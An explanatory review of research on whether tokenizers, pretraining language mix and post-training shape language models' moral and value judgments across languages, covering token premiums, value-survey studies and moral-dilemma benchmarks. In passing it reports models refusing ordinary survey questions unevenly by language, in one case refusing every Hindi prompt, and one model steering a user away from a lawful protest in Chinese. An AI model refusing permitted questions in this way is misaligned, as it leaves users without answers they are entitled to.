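# Whether tokenizers and pretraining language mix shape a model's moral and emotional reasoning

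## Tokens, training data and the question being asked

Large language models sometimes judge the same story differently in different languages. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives the example of a rich couple who refuse to help their son's girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. She is recovering from addiction and became pregnant after six months with their son. A model condemned the parents' ultimatum when given the story in English but supported it when given a Chinese translation.

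The verdict may have differed in Chinese because the model learned more deference to parents from Chinese text. The translation may also have changed the story's tone, or the model may have understood one version less well. Its developers may have taught it how to behave mostly with English examples. The case may also have been so close that the verdict would have flipped on a second try in English. Some of these possibilities trace back to two choices that developers make before training: how to split each language into units, and how much text of each language to include. It is hard to measure how far each choice shapes a model's moral verdicts and the warmth or sympathy in its answers, because languages that fare badly under one choice usually fare badly under the other.

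### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or a few bytes. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens. Developers choose the tokenizer before training, and replacing it later is difficult because what the model has learned is tied to the old tokens.

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding or a variant of it. The method began in 1994 as a way to compress data, and machine translation researchers adopted it in 2016 to handle rare words (Churchill and Skiena, 2026, *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*). It starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, now often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

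Churchill and Skiena run it on the string "she_shakes_shoes", which has 16 characters. The pair "s" and "h" occurs three times, more than any other, so "sh" becomes a token. The pairs "_" and "sh" and "e" and "s" then occur twice each, so "_sh" and "es" become tokens too. No pair now occurs more than once, so the procedure stops. The string is now nine tokens: sh, e, _sh, a, k, es, _sh, o, es.

The method uses only counts, with no dictionary or grammar. If the text is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in a language that makes up little of the text stay in fragments. Many scripts are also at a disadvantage because of how computers store characters. A Latin letter takes one byte and a Chinese or Hindi character takes three, so when a character has no token of its own, a tokenizer that falls back on bytes may use three tokens for it. Churchill and Skiena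 found that, of some 61,000 possible three-byte characters, the vocabulary of GPT-2 (2019) covers 195 and that of GPT-4o (2024) covers 4,561.

### Fertility and the tokenization premium

Two measures describe the result, and researchers often blur them. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) puts it at 1.3 for English, 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German with the tokenizer of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The tokenization premium compares whole texts: the tokens that a text needs in one language, divided by the tokens that its English translation needs. Some simple algebra connects the two:

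premium = (fertility in the language ÷ fertility in English) × (words in the language ÷ words in English)

People forget the second factor. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) shows why it matters by printing one greeting in 20 languages, with token counts for the company's old and new tokenizers. The greeting introduces GPT-4o by name as "a new type of language model" and ends with a pleasantry. The figures below count words by the spaces between them.

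| | English | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 17 | 13 | 17 |
| Tokens, old tokenizer | 27 | 39 | 90 |
| Tokens, new tokenizer | 24 | 30 | 31 |
| Fertility, new tokenizer | 1.41 | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Premium, old tokenizer | 1.00 | 1.44 | 3.33 |
| Premium, new tokenizer | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.29 |

Turkish does worse than Hindi on the new tokenizer when measured by fertility, but slightly better when measured by premium. Turkish uses suffixes for what English and Hindi express with separate words, so its words are longer and split into more tokens, but it needs fewer words to say the same thing.

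This confusion also affects published figures. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) defines the premium as a ratio of fertilities but interprets it as the extra tokens speakers need to express the same meaning. That interpretation is correct only when both texts have the same number of words. Somide reports a premium of 7.4 for Amharic on the GPT-5 tokenizer. Churchill and Skiena divide token counts sentence by sentence and get 5.91 for GPT-4o, which uses the same tokenizer, on sentences from the same family of translations. The different definitions probably explain most of the gap, since Amharic also builds long words.

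Fertility is also a weak measure for languages that put no spaces between words. In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) counted words by spaces, so a Thai "word" was often an entire phrase, and obtained 10.9 tokens per "word" on the Gemma 2 tokenizer. *Tokka-Bench* counted characters instead and reports 0.37 tokens per character for Thai on Gemma 3. The tokenizers differ, but most of the gap comes from the unit. A correlation between fertility and anything else can therefore depend on how the researcher treated three or four Asian languages.

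The premium avoids this problem as long as the texts are true translations. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measured it on 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into the languages of India. Some of their figures:

| Language (script) | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 4.43 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
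| Bengali (Bengali) | 5.90 | 5.04 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Odia (Odia) | 12.48 | 9.73 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 8.93 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo (Latin) | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Sarvam is an Indian developer. The later Qwen3 is no better. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found that it needs over four times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and about ten times as many for Odia. GPT-4o's figure for Hindi is 1.57 here but 1.29 for the greeting, which shows that short everyday sentences make a tokenizer look more efficient than it is.

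A language's token premium depends on the tokenizer. Odia needs nearly ten times as many tokens as English on Qwen2.5 but less than one and a half times as many on Sarvam-30B, so any claim that Odia is fragmented has to specify the model. Across the 111 languages that Mehta and colleagues tested, script predicted fragmentation better than the amount of available text did. Hindi, which has plenty of text, was far more fragmented than many Latin-script languages with little. Latin script doesn't guarantee a low premium, though. Mizo uses it and still has a premium near 1.8 or above on every tokenizer in the table.

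A low premium doesn't always mean that a tokenizer represents a language well. Churchill and Skiena report a premium of 0.29 for Chinese on the tokenizer of T5, an older Google model trained on four European languages, and suggest that its vocabulary must include many Chinese characters. But by their own count, the vocabulary has only ten three-byte characters of any kind. The tokenizer more likely replaces whole stretches of Chinese with a single "unknown" marker, which lowers the token count by discarding the text.

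Outsiders cannot inspect the tokenizers of several leading models. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) had to rely on token counts from Anthropic's API to measure Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's documentation, the tokenizer of its recent Opus models produces roughly 30 per cent more tokens for the same text than earlier Claude models did, so token counts do not always fall with each generation.

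### The language mix

The other design choice is the language mix, which is the share of each language in the pretraining text. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. Languages are unevenly represented on the web. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) drew on a web corpus for eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, and sampling in proportion to word counts would have made 94.3 per cent of the training text English.

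Developers who want a flatter mix usually raise each language's share to a power *a* between 0 and 1 and then rescale so that the results add up to one:

new share of language *i* = (share of *i*)^*a* ÷ sum over all languages of (share)^*a*

With *a* = 1 the language mix stays the same, and with *a* = 0 every language gets the same amount. Many papers write 1/τ in place of *a* and call τ the temperature. According to *How Robust is Neural Machine Translation to Language Imbalance* (2022), *a* is usually between 0.2 and 0.7 for multilingual models.

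Suppose three languages make up 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the text, and *a* = 0.3. Raising each share to the power *a* gives 0.9^0.3 ≈ 0.969, 0.09^0.3 ≈ 0.486 and 0.01^0.3 ≈ 0.251, which sum to 1.706. Dividing each by the sum gives about 57, 28 and 15 per cent. The largest language's share falls from 90 times the smallest's to just under four times.

The extra text for the smallest language usually comes from repetition. If the training run is as long as the corpus, the model in this example passes over the smallest language almost 15 times and over the largest less than once. To limit this repetition, *UniMax* (2023) proposes splitting the budget evenly but capping the number of times any language's text may repeat. Performance on the large languages also suffers. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a trial of *a* = 0.3 on a small model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly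 a model predicts text, worsened from 7.37 to 8.42 on one well-supplied language and improved from 3.86 to 3.22 on a low-resource language, one with little text in the training data. The developers cared more about the large languages, so they didn't change the mix.

None of this is evidence about the tokenizer, because the tokenizer has its own training data. Byte-pair encoding runs on one sample of text and pretraining on another, and the two need not match. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models on public web corpora with a tokenizer from the French company Mistral. *Language Equality has a Price* notes that Mistral-Large-3, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra and the Swiss model Apertus all use the same tokenizer. Their fertility is therefore identical in every language, so if one of them gives harsher or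 colder answers in Polish and the others do not, the tokenizer cannot fully explain the difference. The languages a model supports may also differ from those its tokenizer handles efficiently. Qwen officially supports Odia, yet its tokenizer breaks Odia into smaller pieces than it does some unsupported languages, including Amharic.

Post-training follows pretraining and turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people, or other models, rate highly. Much of how a chatbot behaves towards users, including when it refuses and how it consoles, comes from post-training. Post-training data also has a language mix, and outsiders know even less about it than about the pretraining mix.

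### Why a verdict might change

A model may answer the same moral question differently in two languages because it understands one of them less well. It may have been trained on too little text in that language, or its tokenizer may split the text into pieces too small to carry much meaning, so the model loses track of who did what to whom. Its verdict then concerns a garbled story and reveals little about its values. Plain factual questions about the story would expose the problem. This explanation fits the paternity test poorly, because Chinese is among the languages with the most training data, and Churchill and Skiena put its premium at 1.26 on GPT-4o's tokenizer, below that of Vietnamese, which uses Latin letters.

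Alternatively, the model may understand both versions but have learned different values from the text in each language. People writing in Chinese about what parents may demand of a son's girlfriend might, on average, say different things from people writing about it in English. In that case the language mix matters, although what the text says should matter more than how much of it there is. A tokenizer can blur a word's meaning by cutting it into five pieces, but it is hard to see why that would favour loyalty over fairness. If learned values are the cause, the shift should run in a consistent direction, still appear when checks confirm that the model understands both versions, and somewhat resemble the views of people who speak the language.

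Uneven post-training can look like either of these. A model that learned to be careful and kind from mostly English examples may be less so in Odia, even if it reads Odia well. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found that the internal state of one Qwen model differs across languages when it acts as an assistant. They name pretraining and post-training as possible causes but could not separate the two without access to the training data. Most outside researchers also lack that access, so the best they can do is compare a pretrained model with its finished version, where the developer has published both.

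The translation itself may affect the verdicts. The software that Li and colleagues used to put English stories into Chinese translated "frenemy" as "plastic sister" and changed YouTube clips to videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform. These are good translations, but they move the story to China, so a reader might reasonably apply Chinese expectations to the people in it. A literal version would have avoided that but sounded foreign, which could also sway a verdict.

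Models' verdicts vary from one run to the next, so a difference between languages counts as cross-lingual inconsistency only if it exceeds the variation within one language. Differences in length can also distort the comparison. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models' written reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long as in English, and shorter reasoning went with more lenient verdicts. Developers and researchers often limit answers by token count, which allows less text in some languages than in others. Arimbur and colleagues point out that a fixed window holds 1/*P* as much text in a language with premium *P*. By that arithmetic, a cap of 1,000 tokens on Qwen2.5 leaves a model writing in Odia with room for about a tenth of what it could say in English. Any resulting change in its verdict would be an effect of the tokenizer, but not an effect on the model's values.

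Several of these causes can operate at once. Li and colleagues use a more careful design than most, but they still list tokenization among the confounds they cannot fully exclude.

### Why languages make poor data points

Many studies try to separate these causes by testing many languages and checking what the differences in verdicts correlate with. They attribute the differences to the tokenizer if verdicts move further from the English ones as fertility rises, and to the language mix if verdicts move further as a language's share of the training text falls. This method has a serious flaw, because statistical tests of correlation assume that data points are independent, and languages are mostly not independent of one another.

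In the figures of Arimbur and colleagues, ten of the 25 entries use the Devanagari script, and all ten have premiums between 4.68 and 5.04 on the GPT-4 tokenizer. The four large languages of southern India, which belong to one family but have their own scripts, have premiums between 7.63 and 8.94. These 14 entries are therefore closer to two independent data points than to 14. The Devanagari languages also share much vocabulary, grammar, religious literature and family custom, so a model that treated all ten alike might be responding to any of these rather than to the premium. Anthropologists have known this difficulty since the 1880s as Galton's problem, which is that neighbouring or related societies do not count as separate cases.

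The suspected causes are also correlated. A language with little text on the web tends to get few tokens in the vocabulary, a small share of pretraining, few post-training examples and worse machine translation. It often also has a non-Latin script and a culture far from that of the English-speaking web. Chiu found that tokenizer measures predict how well models score in different languages on a multilingual test, but warned that pretraining data may explain part of this relationship.

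Statistical controls help somewhat. For each of 31 languages, Yoo and colleagues extracted the direction inside the model that separates its ordinary assistant behaviour from role-play. The more web pages a language had, the closer its direction lay to the English one (a rank correlation of 0.77), and the trend persisted when they controlled for fertility. But with so few languages, and even fewer independent ones, a control cannot cleanly separate the effects of fertility and training share, which are correlated. Web share is also only a proxy for a language's share of the training data, which Alibaba has not published. Chinese has one of the largest web shares in the set, yet its direction was further from the English one than that of any other language with a large web share.

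Changing one factor while holding the rest constant gives stronger evidence. For example, many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters, which keeps the words the same but changes how they are tokenized. Arimbur and colleagues found that on Qwen2.5, Hindi written this way takes 43 per cent as many tokens as it does in Devanagari. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since romanized Hindi is rarer in formal text and more common in chat. Training two models that differ only in their tokenizer or only in their language mix is a cleaner test, but much more expensive.

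Researchers who study people faced the same difficulty long before language models existed. The strong form of linguistic relativity, also called the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, holds that a language determines what its speakers can think. The weak form holds only that a language influences what they habitually notice, remember or judge. Few scholars now defend the strong form, and the dispute over the weak one is largely about whether language or the culture that comes with it causes a given difference between two groups of speakers.

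## Value questionnaires put to models in several languages

Researchers now give language models the questionnaires that social scientists have long used to compare the values of whole populations. The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, asks people in dozens of countries about family, work, religion, politics and morals. In one group of questions, respondents rate acts such as divorce or dodging a fare from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The European Values Study shares many of these items. Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which grew out of a survey of one large company's employees, uses 24 questions to give a country six scores, including one for individualism. Some researchers instead use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person gives to concerns such as care, loyalty and purity.

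The procedure is much the same for all of these questionnaires. Researchers obtain the questions in several languages, add an instruction to reply with a number, and send each question to the model many times, usually in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones. They can then measure how much the average answers shift between languages. A large shift does not necessarily mean that the answers match local opinion better, so measuring that match requires comparing the answers in each language with those of people who speak it.

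Models' answers can correlate strongly with people's and still differ from them widely. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 questions to ten models in eleven languages, each paired with a country. In the ten countries with survey data on whether homosexuality is justifiable, people's average answers ranged from 1.6 in Iran to 9.0 in the Netherlands. The models' averages, over all the prompts aimed at each country, ranged from 7.8 for Iran to 10.0 for the Netherlands. The correlation between the two sets of averages is about 0.92, but correlation only measures whether they rise and fall together. The models' overall average was more than four points higher than people's, and their country averages covered less than a third of the range that people's did.

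### How far answers shift with the language

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, measured only how a model's answers shift between languages. They tested whether a multilingual model answers like a polyglot, who gives the same opinion in any language, or like a multitude of monolingual models. They used 24 questions from the European Values Study in eight European languages, with the survey's own human translations. Each question's five possible answers appeared in all 120 orders, with letters or numbers as labels and three prompt endings. Across the eight languages, that makes 5,760 prompts per question for each model.

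The researchers screened more than thirty open-weight models and kept the seven most consistent. The threshold was low, since a model passed if it gave its most common answer more than 40 per cent of the time, and chance would give 20 per cent. Even the most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer to only 59 per cent of the prompts, or 77 per cent when the five answers were merged into agree, neutral and disagree.

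To find out how much of this instability came from language, they used mutual information, which measures how much one fact reduces uncertainty about another:

information from language = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty once the language is known

For Qwen2.5-72B, the uncertainty was 0.86 bits, and knowing the language removed 0.28 bits, about a third. For the other six models, the share was between a sixth and a third. Knowing the order of the answers removed about as much uncertainty, but order has 120 possible values and language only eight, so order can look more informative by chance. After Labat and colleagues corrected for this, language removed more uncertainty than order in every model.

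The effect of language depended heavily on the question. All seven models rejected preferring men over women for jobs in all eight languages. They also agreed that same-sex couples make equally good parents, except for one neutral result among the 56 combinations of model and language. But on whether work should come before spare time, Llama-3.1-70B mostly agreed in two languages, mostly disagreed in three, and was mostly neutral in three. The other questions with large language effects were about needing a job to develop one's talents, having children as a duty to society, and caring for ailing parents.

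This difference between topics is evidence against explaining the shifts by poor understanding or a bad tokenizer alone. A model reads the questions about same-sex parents and spare time in the same language and through the same tokenizer, so a general loss of meaning should affect both. Those causes are still possible, because a firmly trained answer might stay the same when the model understands the question poorly, while a weak preference would change. Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training may have fixed the answers on gender, sexuality and the environment, since developers train assistants to avoid harm and discrimination. That training is less relevant to questions about leisure.

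Newer models show a similar split between topics. In an informal test in March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company scored topics from 0 to 100 on how important and positive they are for society. The models generally scored homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower in Arabic, and religion higher, while their scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed comparatively little. The test used 20 samples per topic in only four languages, so it shows that the shifts persist but is weak evidence of their size.

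The same change of language can also shift two models' answers in opposite directions. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked models how important religion is, on a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). The models averaged 1.9 in Arabic and 3.4 in Chinese, much as one would expect, but DeepSeek-V3 rated religion less important in Arabic (3.5) than in Chinese (3.0). If the translation or the outlook of a language's speakers were the whole cause, all the models' answers should have shifted the same way.

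In a 2025 study, Aksoy gave models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in eight languages. The study was an early report that moral profiles vary with language, but it is now mostly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the models.

### Whether answers move towards local opinion

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté designed their experiment to separate the effect of a language from that of naming a culture. They asked each question in the local language "from the perspective of a human", in the local language from the perspective of, say, a Turkish person, and in English from that same perspective. They ran each combination up to 12 times. The table gives their averages for the ten models, most of them from 2024. Spread is the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean. Match is the correlation, across countries, between the models' answers and people's.

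| | Spread, World Values Survey | Match, World Values Survey | Match, Hofstede scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.21 | – | – |
| Local language only | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, nationality named | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, nationality named | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Changing only the language moved the answers nearly as much as naming a nationality in English did, but the answers matched the World Values Survey only about half as well and Hofstede's scores about a fifth as well. Chance variation cannot account for most of the movement, because repeated runs of one prompt had a spread of about 0.10, and averaging twelve of them should cut that to roughly 0.03. The language therefore moves the answers mostly in directions that have little to do with the people who speak it.

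The average spread also does not show that the models shifted least on some of the issues that divide countries most. On abortion, the spread between countries was 0.45 for people, but the models' spread was 0.07 when only the language changed. On whether it matters to know about science in daily life, the spread was 0.22 for people and 0.42 for the models, and the match between their answers was slightly negative.

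A model's whole set of answers can also be compared with those of people in each country. When the prompt was in Arabic and named no nationality, the model's answers had a correlation of 0.26 with those of Egyptians and 0.69 with those of Germans. In Hindi, the figures were 0.25 for Indians and 0.67 for Germans. Averaged over all eleven languages, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.75 for Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and no higher than 0.35 for any other country. These four countries gave similar answers in the survey, so a model that matches one will match the rest, which helps explain Japan's place in the group. Prompting in a country's own language raised the correlation with that country by 0.08 on average, although prompting in Russian lowered the correlation with Russia.

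The pattern was much the same for Chinese, American and European models. It also fits poorly with the languages developers say their models support. Meta tuned Llama 3.1 for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet its answers matched Dutch and Japanese opinion much better than Indian or Brazilian opinion. The overall amount of English text in training may still matter, but these experiments cannot test that because they compare finished models whose training data is mostly secret.

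Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, covered far more languages with a single model, GPT-4o mini. They asked it to rate 13 acts, ten times in each language that the two surveys had used. The answers varied by language but did not reliably cluster by language family. They matched survey responses best for English-speaking and Western European countries. On divorce, abortion, homosexuality, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers clustered around Western averages. Its ratings of bribery and tax cheating were almost equally harsh in every language, and harsher than people's. Its ratings of political violence varied widely across languages, although people nearly everywhere reject it. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model may interpret the phrase differently in different languages, in which case the variation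 would reflect a difference in meaning rather than values.

Their study also shows why language is a poor stand-in for country. One set of Spanish answers represents twelve countries, from Mexico to Uruguay, and one set of Arabic answers represents seven. A model cannot match Guatemalan and Uruguayan opinion separately if its only information about the country is that the question is in Spanish.

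Most speakers of Danish live in one country, as do most speakers of Dutch, so a model's answers in either language can be compared fairly well with opinion in that country. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested three of Google's Gemma 2 models and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, in these two languages, English and Portuguese. They reasoned that if values come from pretraining text, a model's answers in Danish should match Danish opinion, and if values come from mostly English post-training, those answers should match American opinion. The results did not settle the question, because five of the six models were closer to American than to local opinion in Dutch, three were in Danish, and none were in Portuguese.

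Models with better language skills did not reliably match speakers more closely either. Among the Gemma models, those with higher scores on tests in a language matched its speakers more closely in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this held only for English, and in Dutch the more capable models matched speakers less closely. Each of these trends rests on only three models. The best predictor of a close match was how consistently a model answered when Rystrøm and colleagues repeated a topic.

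That is partly a matter of arithmetic, because an unreliable measure cannot correlate well with anything. A standard formula in psychology gives the approximate ceiling:

highest likely correlation = √(consistency of the model × consistency of the survey)

Resampling the survey gave a consistency between 0.66 and 0.84. If the survey's consistency is 0.75 and a model's is 0.3, the expected correlation between them is at most √(0.75 × 0.3), or about 0.47, even if the model's tendencies match local opinion exactly. The best match in the study was around 0.4. The models were also less consistent outside English, so a worse match in Danish could come from noisier answers rather than different values.

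### Why some tests find the same answers everywhere

Other testers have found surprisingly little difference between languages. The journalist Kelsey Piper paid translators to translate 15 English questions, based on the World Values Survey, into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She then sent the questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp three times in each language. *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (Piper, 2025) reports that the answers were mostly secular and liberal in all six languages. The models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's. They told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault, and advised a parent with doubts about a gay son to be supportive.

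Much of the conflict with the other studies comes from the choice of questions. Labat and colleagues also found near-total agreement across languages on gender equality and homosexuality. With three runs per language, Piper could detect a reversal but not a half-point shift. A shift can also be real without changing the general outlook. In the homosexuality example above, the models' averages differed by about two points between countries, but even the lowest, for Iran, indicated more acceptance than the average for American respondents.

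Piper suggests another explanation, that reasoning in English could make answers in different languages more alike. In the chat window, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its reasoning in English before answering in the user's language. This cannot explain the results for GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, but it is still a good reason to distinguish the input language from the reasoning language, as studies of moral dilemmas have begun to do.

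When Piper asked which qualities children should learn at home, the answers varied more. GPT-4o put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English, but DeepSeek put tolerance first in Chinese. Piper warns against reading culture into what may be random variation, and the larger sample of Rigouts Terryn and Bulté supports the warning. In prompts aimed at China, the models chose hard work 99 per cent of the time and manners 26 per cent, compared with 71 and 84 per cent among Chinese respondents. The models therefore exaggerated one supposedly Chinese value and largely missed the more popular one.

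### Objections to the method

Models refuse more questions in some languages than in others, which leaves uneven gaps in the data. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's prompts did not specify a perspective, GPT-4 gave a usable answer to 91 per cent of them in English and 36 per cent in Farsi. It also switched between answering as a person and as a machine. It sometimes rated leisure "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI needs no leisure. The average answer could therefore differ between languages even if the model's values did not. Asking for a human perspective reduced the problem. Refusals cannot fully explain the results, because Qwen answered every prompt in every language and still showed the same general pattern as the other models.

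Refusals also don't depend in any simple way on how much text a language has. Piper found more refusals in English and French than in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese. In the March 2026 test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi and in no other language.

Translation is harder to deal with. The World Values Survey asks in English about "having casual sex". Rigouts Terryn and Bulté point out that the German version specifies frequently changing partners and the Arabic version specifies sex outside marriage. A model with identical views in all three languages might well give three different ratings. They kept the official wording anyway, which was right for comparing a model with local people, because Egyptians and Germans answered those same versions, but it makes comparing the model's German answers with its Arabic ones unfair. New, more literal translations would make the comparison between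 languages fairer and the comparison with local people less fair.

Models' answers also change with details that should not matter, such as the order of the options. Labat and colleagues tested every order but not paraphrases, because they wanted to keep the survey's real questions. A weakness of their method is that they recorded which label, such as A or B, the model rated most likely to come next, instead of letting it write a reply. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté rejected this shortcut, partly because earlier researchers had found that for some models the most likely label differs from the written answer more than half the time, and partly because tokenizers treat languages and scripts differently. Labat and colleagues did check one tokenizer-related detail. Ending the prompt with a space or a new line changes the final tokens, but this had almost no effect on the answers.

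The most basic objection to these questionnaires is that few people ask a chatbot to rate divorce from 1 to 10. Rystrøm and colleagues tried to get closer to ordinary use by having each model imagine a survey of several people and write their replies, with the language as the only hint about who they were. This avoids refusals and forced choices, but it measures what a model predicts people would say, which may differ from the advice it would give. The method also relies on GPT-3.5 Turbo to label each reply as for or against, and that model may make more mistakes in Danish than in English.

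Requests for advice can reveal differences that rating scales miss. One of Piper's questions came from a user who wanted to join a protest against new labour laws but whose sister thought it was dangerous. DeepSeek helped the user reassure the sister in both English and Chinese, but in Chinese it also reliably tried to talk the user out of going and suggested petitions or writing to representatives. In Chinese, ChatGPT readily gave advice on protesting, so language alone does not explain DeepSeek's caution.

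## Moral dilemmas judged in several languages

In a moral dilemma, researchers describe particular people in a difficult situation and ask the model who was right. This is closer to what users bring to a chatbot than a questionnaire in which the model rates acts in general, and researchers can compare the model's verdict with the one people reached on the same case.

The early studies used models that are now obsolete. Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues reported in 2024 that models' ethical reasoning depends on the language of the prompt. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* that Agarwal's group also found GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 weaker in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

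Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,170 scenarios in five languages. On the one-sentence scenarios, GPT-4 gave the expected answer 96.5 per cent of the time in English and 86.7 per cent in Vietnamese. A small Llama 3 model's score fell from 88.3 per cent in English to 63.0 per cent in Indonesian. The expected answers came from English datasets, so a model could be marked wrong for giving the answer most Indonesians would give.

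### Scoring verdicts against local judgments

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tried to remove that unfairness. In the revised version of their study, they tested 13 open-weight models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They prompted each model in the language of the case and told it to reason step by step in that language.

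Farid and colleagues used four benchmarks, two of them originally in English. MoralExceptQA has 148 stories about breaking a rule, and ETHICS is a much larger set with separate parts on everyday morality, justice, duty, welfare and character. The third benchmark, CMoralEval, is Chinese. The researchers used software to translate these three into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, needs no translation because people in each language judged its dilemmas in that language, so the researchers could compare a model's Hindi answers with the majority verdict of Hindi speakers.

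Their score, weighted F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing a verdict and giving it wrongly. If two answers are equally common, guessing at random scores about 0.5 and giving the same answer every time scores about 0.33. The table shows the scores on UniMoral, which has 194 items per language.

| | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 models | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
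| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Average scores are highest in English even when local people supply the reference answers, so an English answer key cannot be the only reason for the gap. A model that had adopted the values of each language's speakers should have scored about equally well in every language.

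Results varied widely between models, however. Llama-3.3-70B scored nearly the same in all six languages. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better in Arabic and Hindi than in English, even though Meta doesn't list Arabic among the languages Llama 3.1 supports. Gemma 4 failed in both Arabic and Hindi, which Google lists as supported. Without the two Llama models, the Hindi average drops from 0.32 to 0.24.

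Misunderstanding alone is unlikely to produce a score as low as 0.13. A model that didn't understand a story and guessed should score around 0.5 if the answers were evenly split. To score 0.13, it has to keep choosing the answer that most annotators rejected, or fail to give a readable answer.

The Hindi results on ETHICS support the same conclusion. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall, scored 0.93 in Hindi on the questions about justice and 0.89 on everyday morality. On the questions about duty, it scored 0.13 in Hindi and 0.93 in English. OLMo-2, which was trained almost entirely on English text, scored 0.90 on the same Hindi questions about duty. Qwen's tokenizer and training text are the same for every part of the test, and its grasp of Hindi presumably is too. Its low score on duty therefore looks more like a problem with the prompt, the answer format or the software that reads the answers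 than an effect of the tokenizer or training languages.

Farid and colleagues give an example that fits this reading. A narrator has stopped exercising with a trainer because she is taking a break after overworking herself, and the model must say whether the explanation is reasonable. It accepted the explanation in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic it called the decision unreasonable on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively, which is a reason to stop. In Hindi it produced no readable verdict. We can infer little about the model's values from either failure.

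Farid and colleagues turned the Chinese benchmark's multiple-choice items into yes-or-no questions by pairing each situation with either the right or the wrong action. The models scored highest in Russian and English, at about 0.51 in both, and lower in the other languages. If right and wrong actions were about equally common, the models did no better than chance in any language, and the ranking of the languages means little.

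### Shared reasoning and weak ties to local values

The models' verdicts varied more across languages than their stated reasons did. Farid and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to score how much each of Qwen3.5-27B's explanations drew on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall welfare, had the largest share of the total weight in five languages, between 0.38 and 0.56. In Hindi, deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, had the largest share, at 0.38.

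They note that the Hindi result fits earlier research on the importance of duty in South Asian moral thought. But the result comes from one model, the same one that collapsed on the Hindi questions about duty. The scoring was also less reliable in Hindi. When an expert rescored 40 explanations, the new scores differed from the originals by an average of 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi.

The other five languages agree partly because every language had the same set of tasks, and some prompts specified which ethical theory to use. In the Hindi prompt for the welfare part of ETHICS, for example, the model is given the role of an expert in utilitarian ethics and has to choose which of two options brings the greatest well-being.

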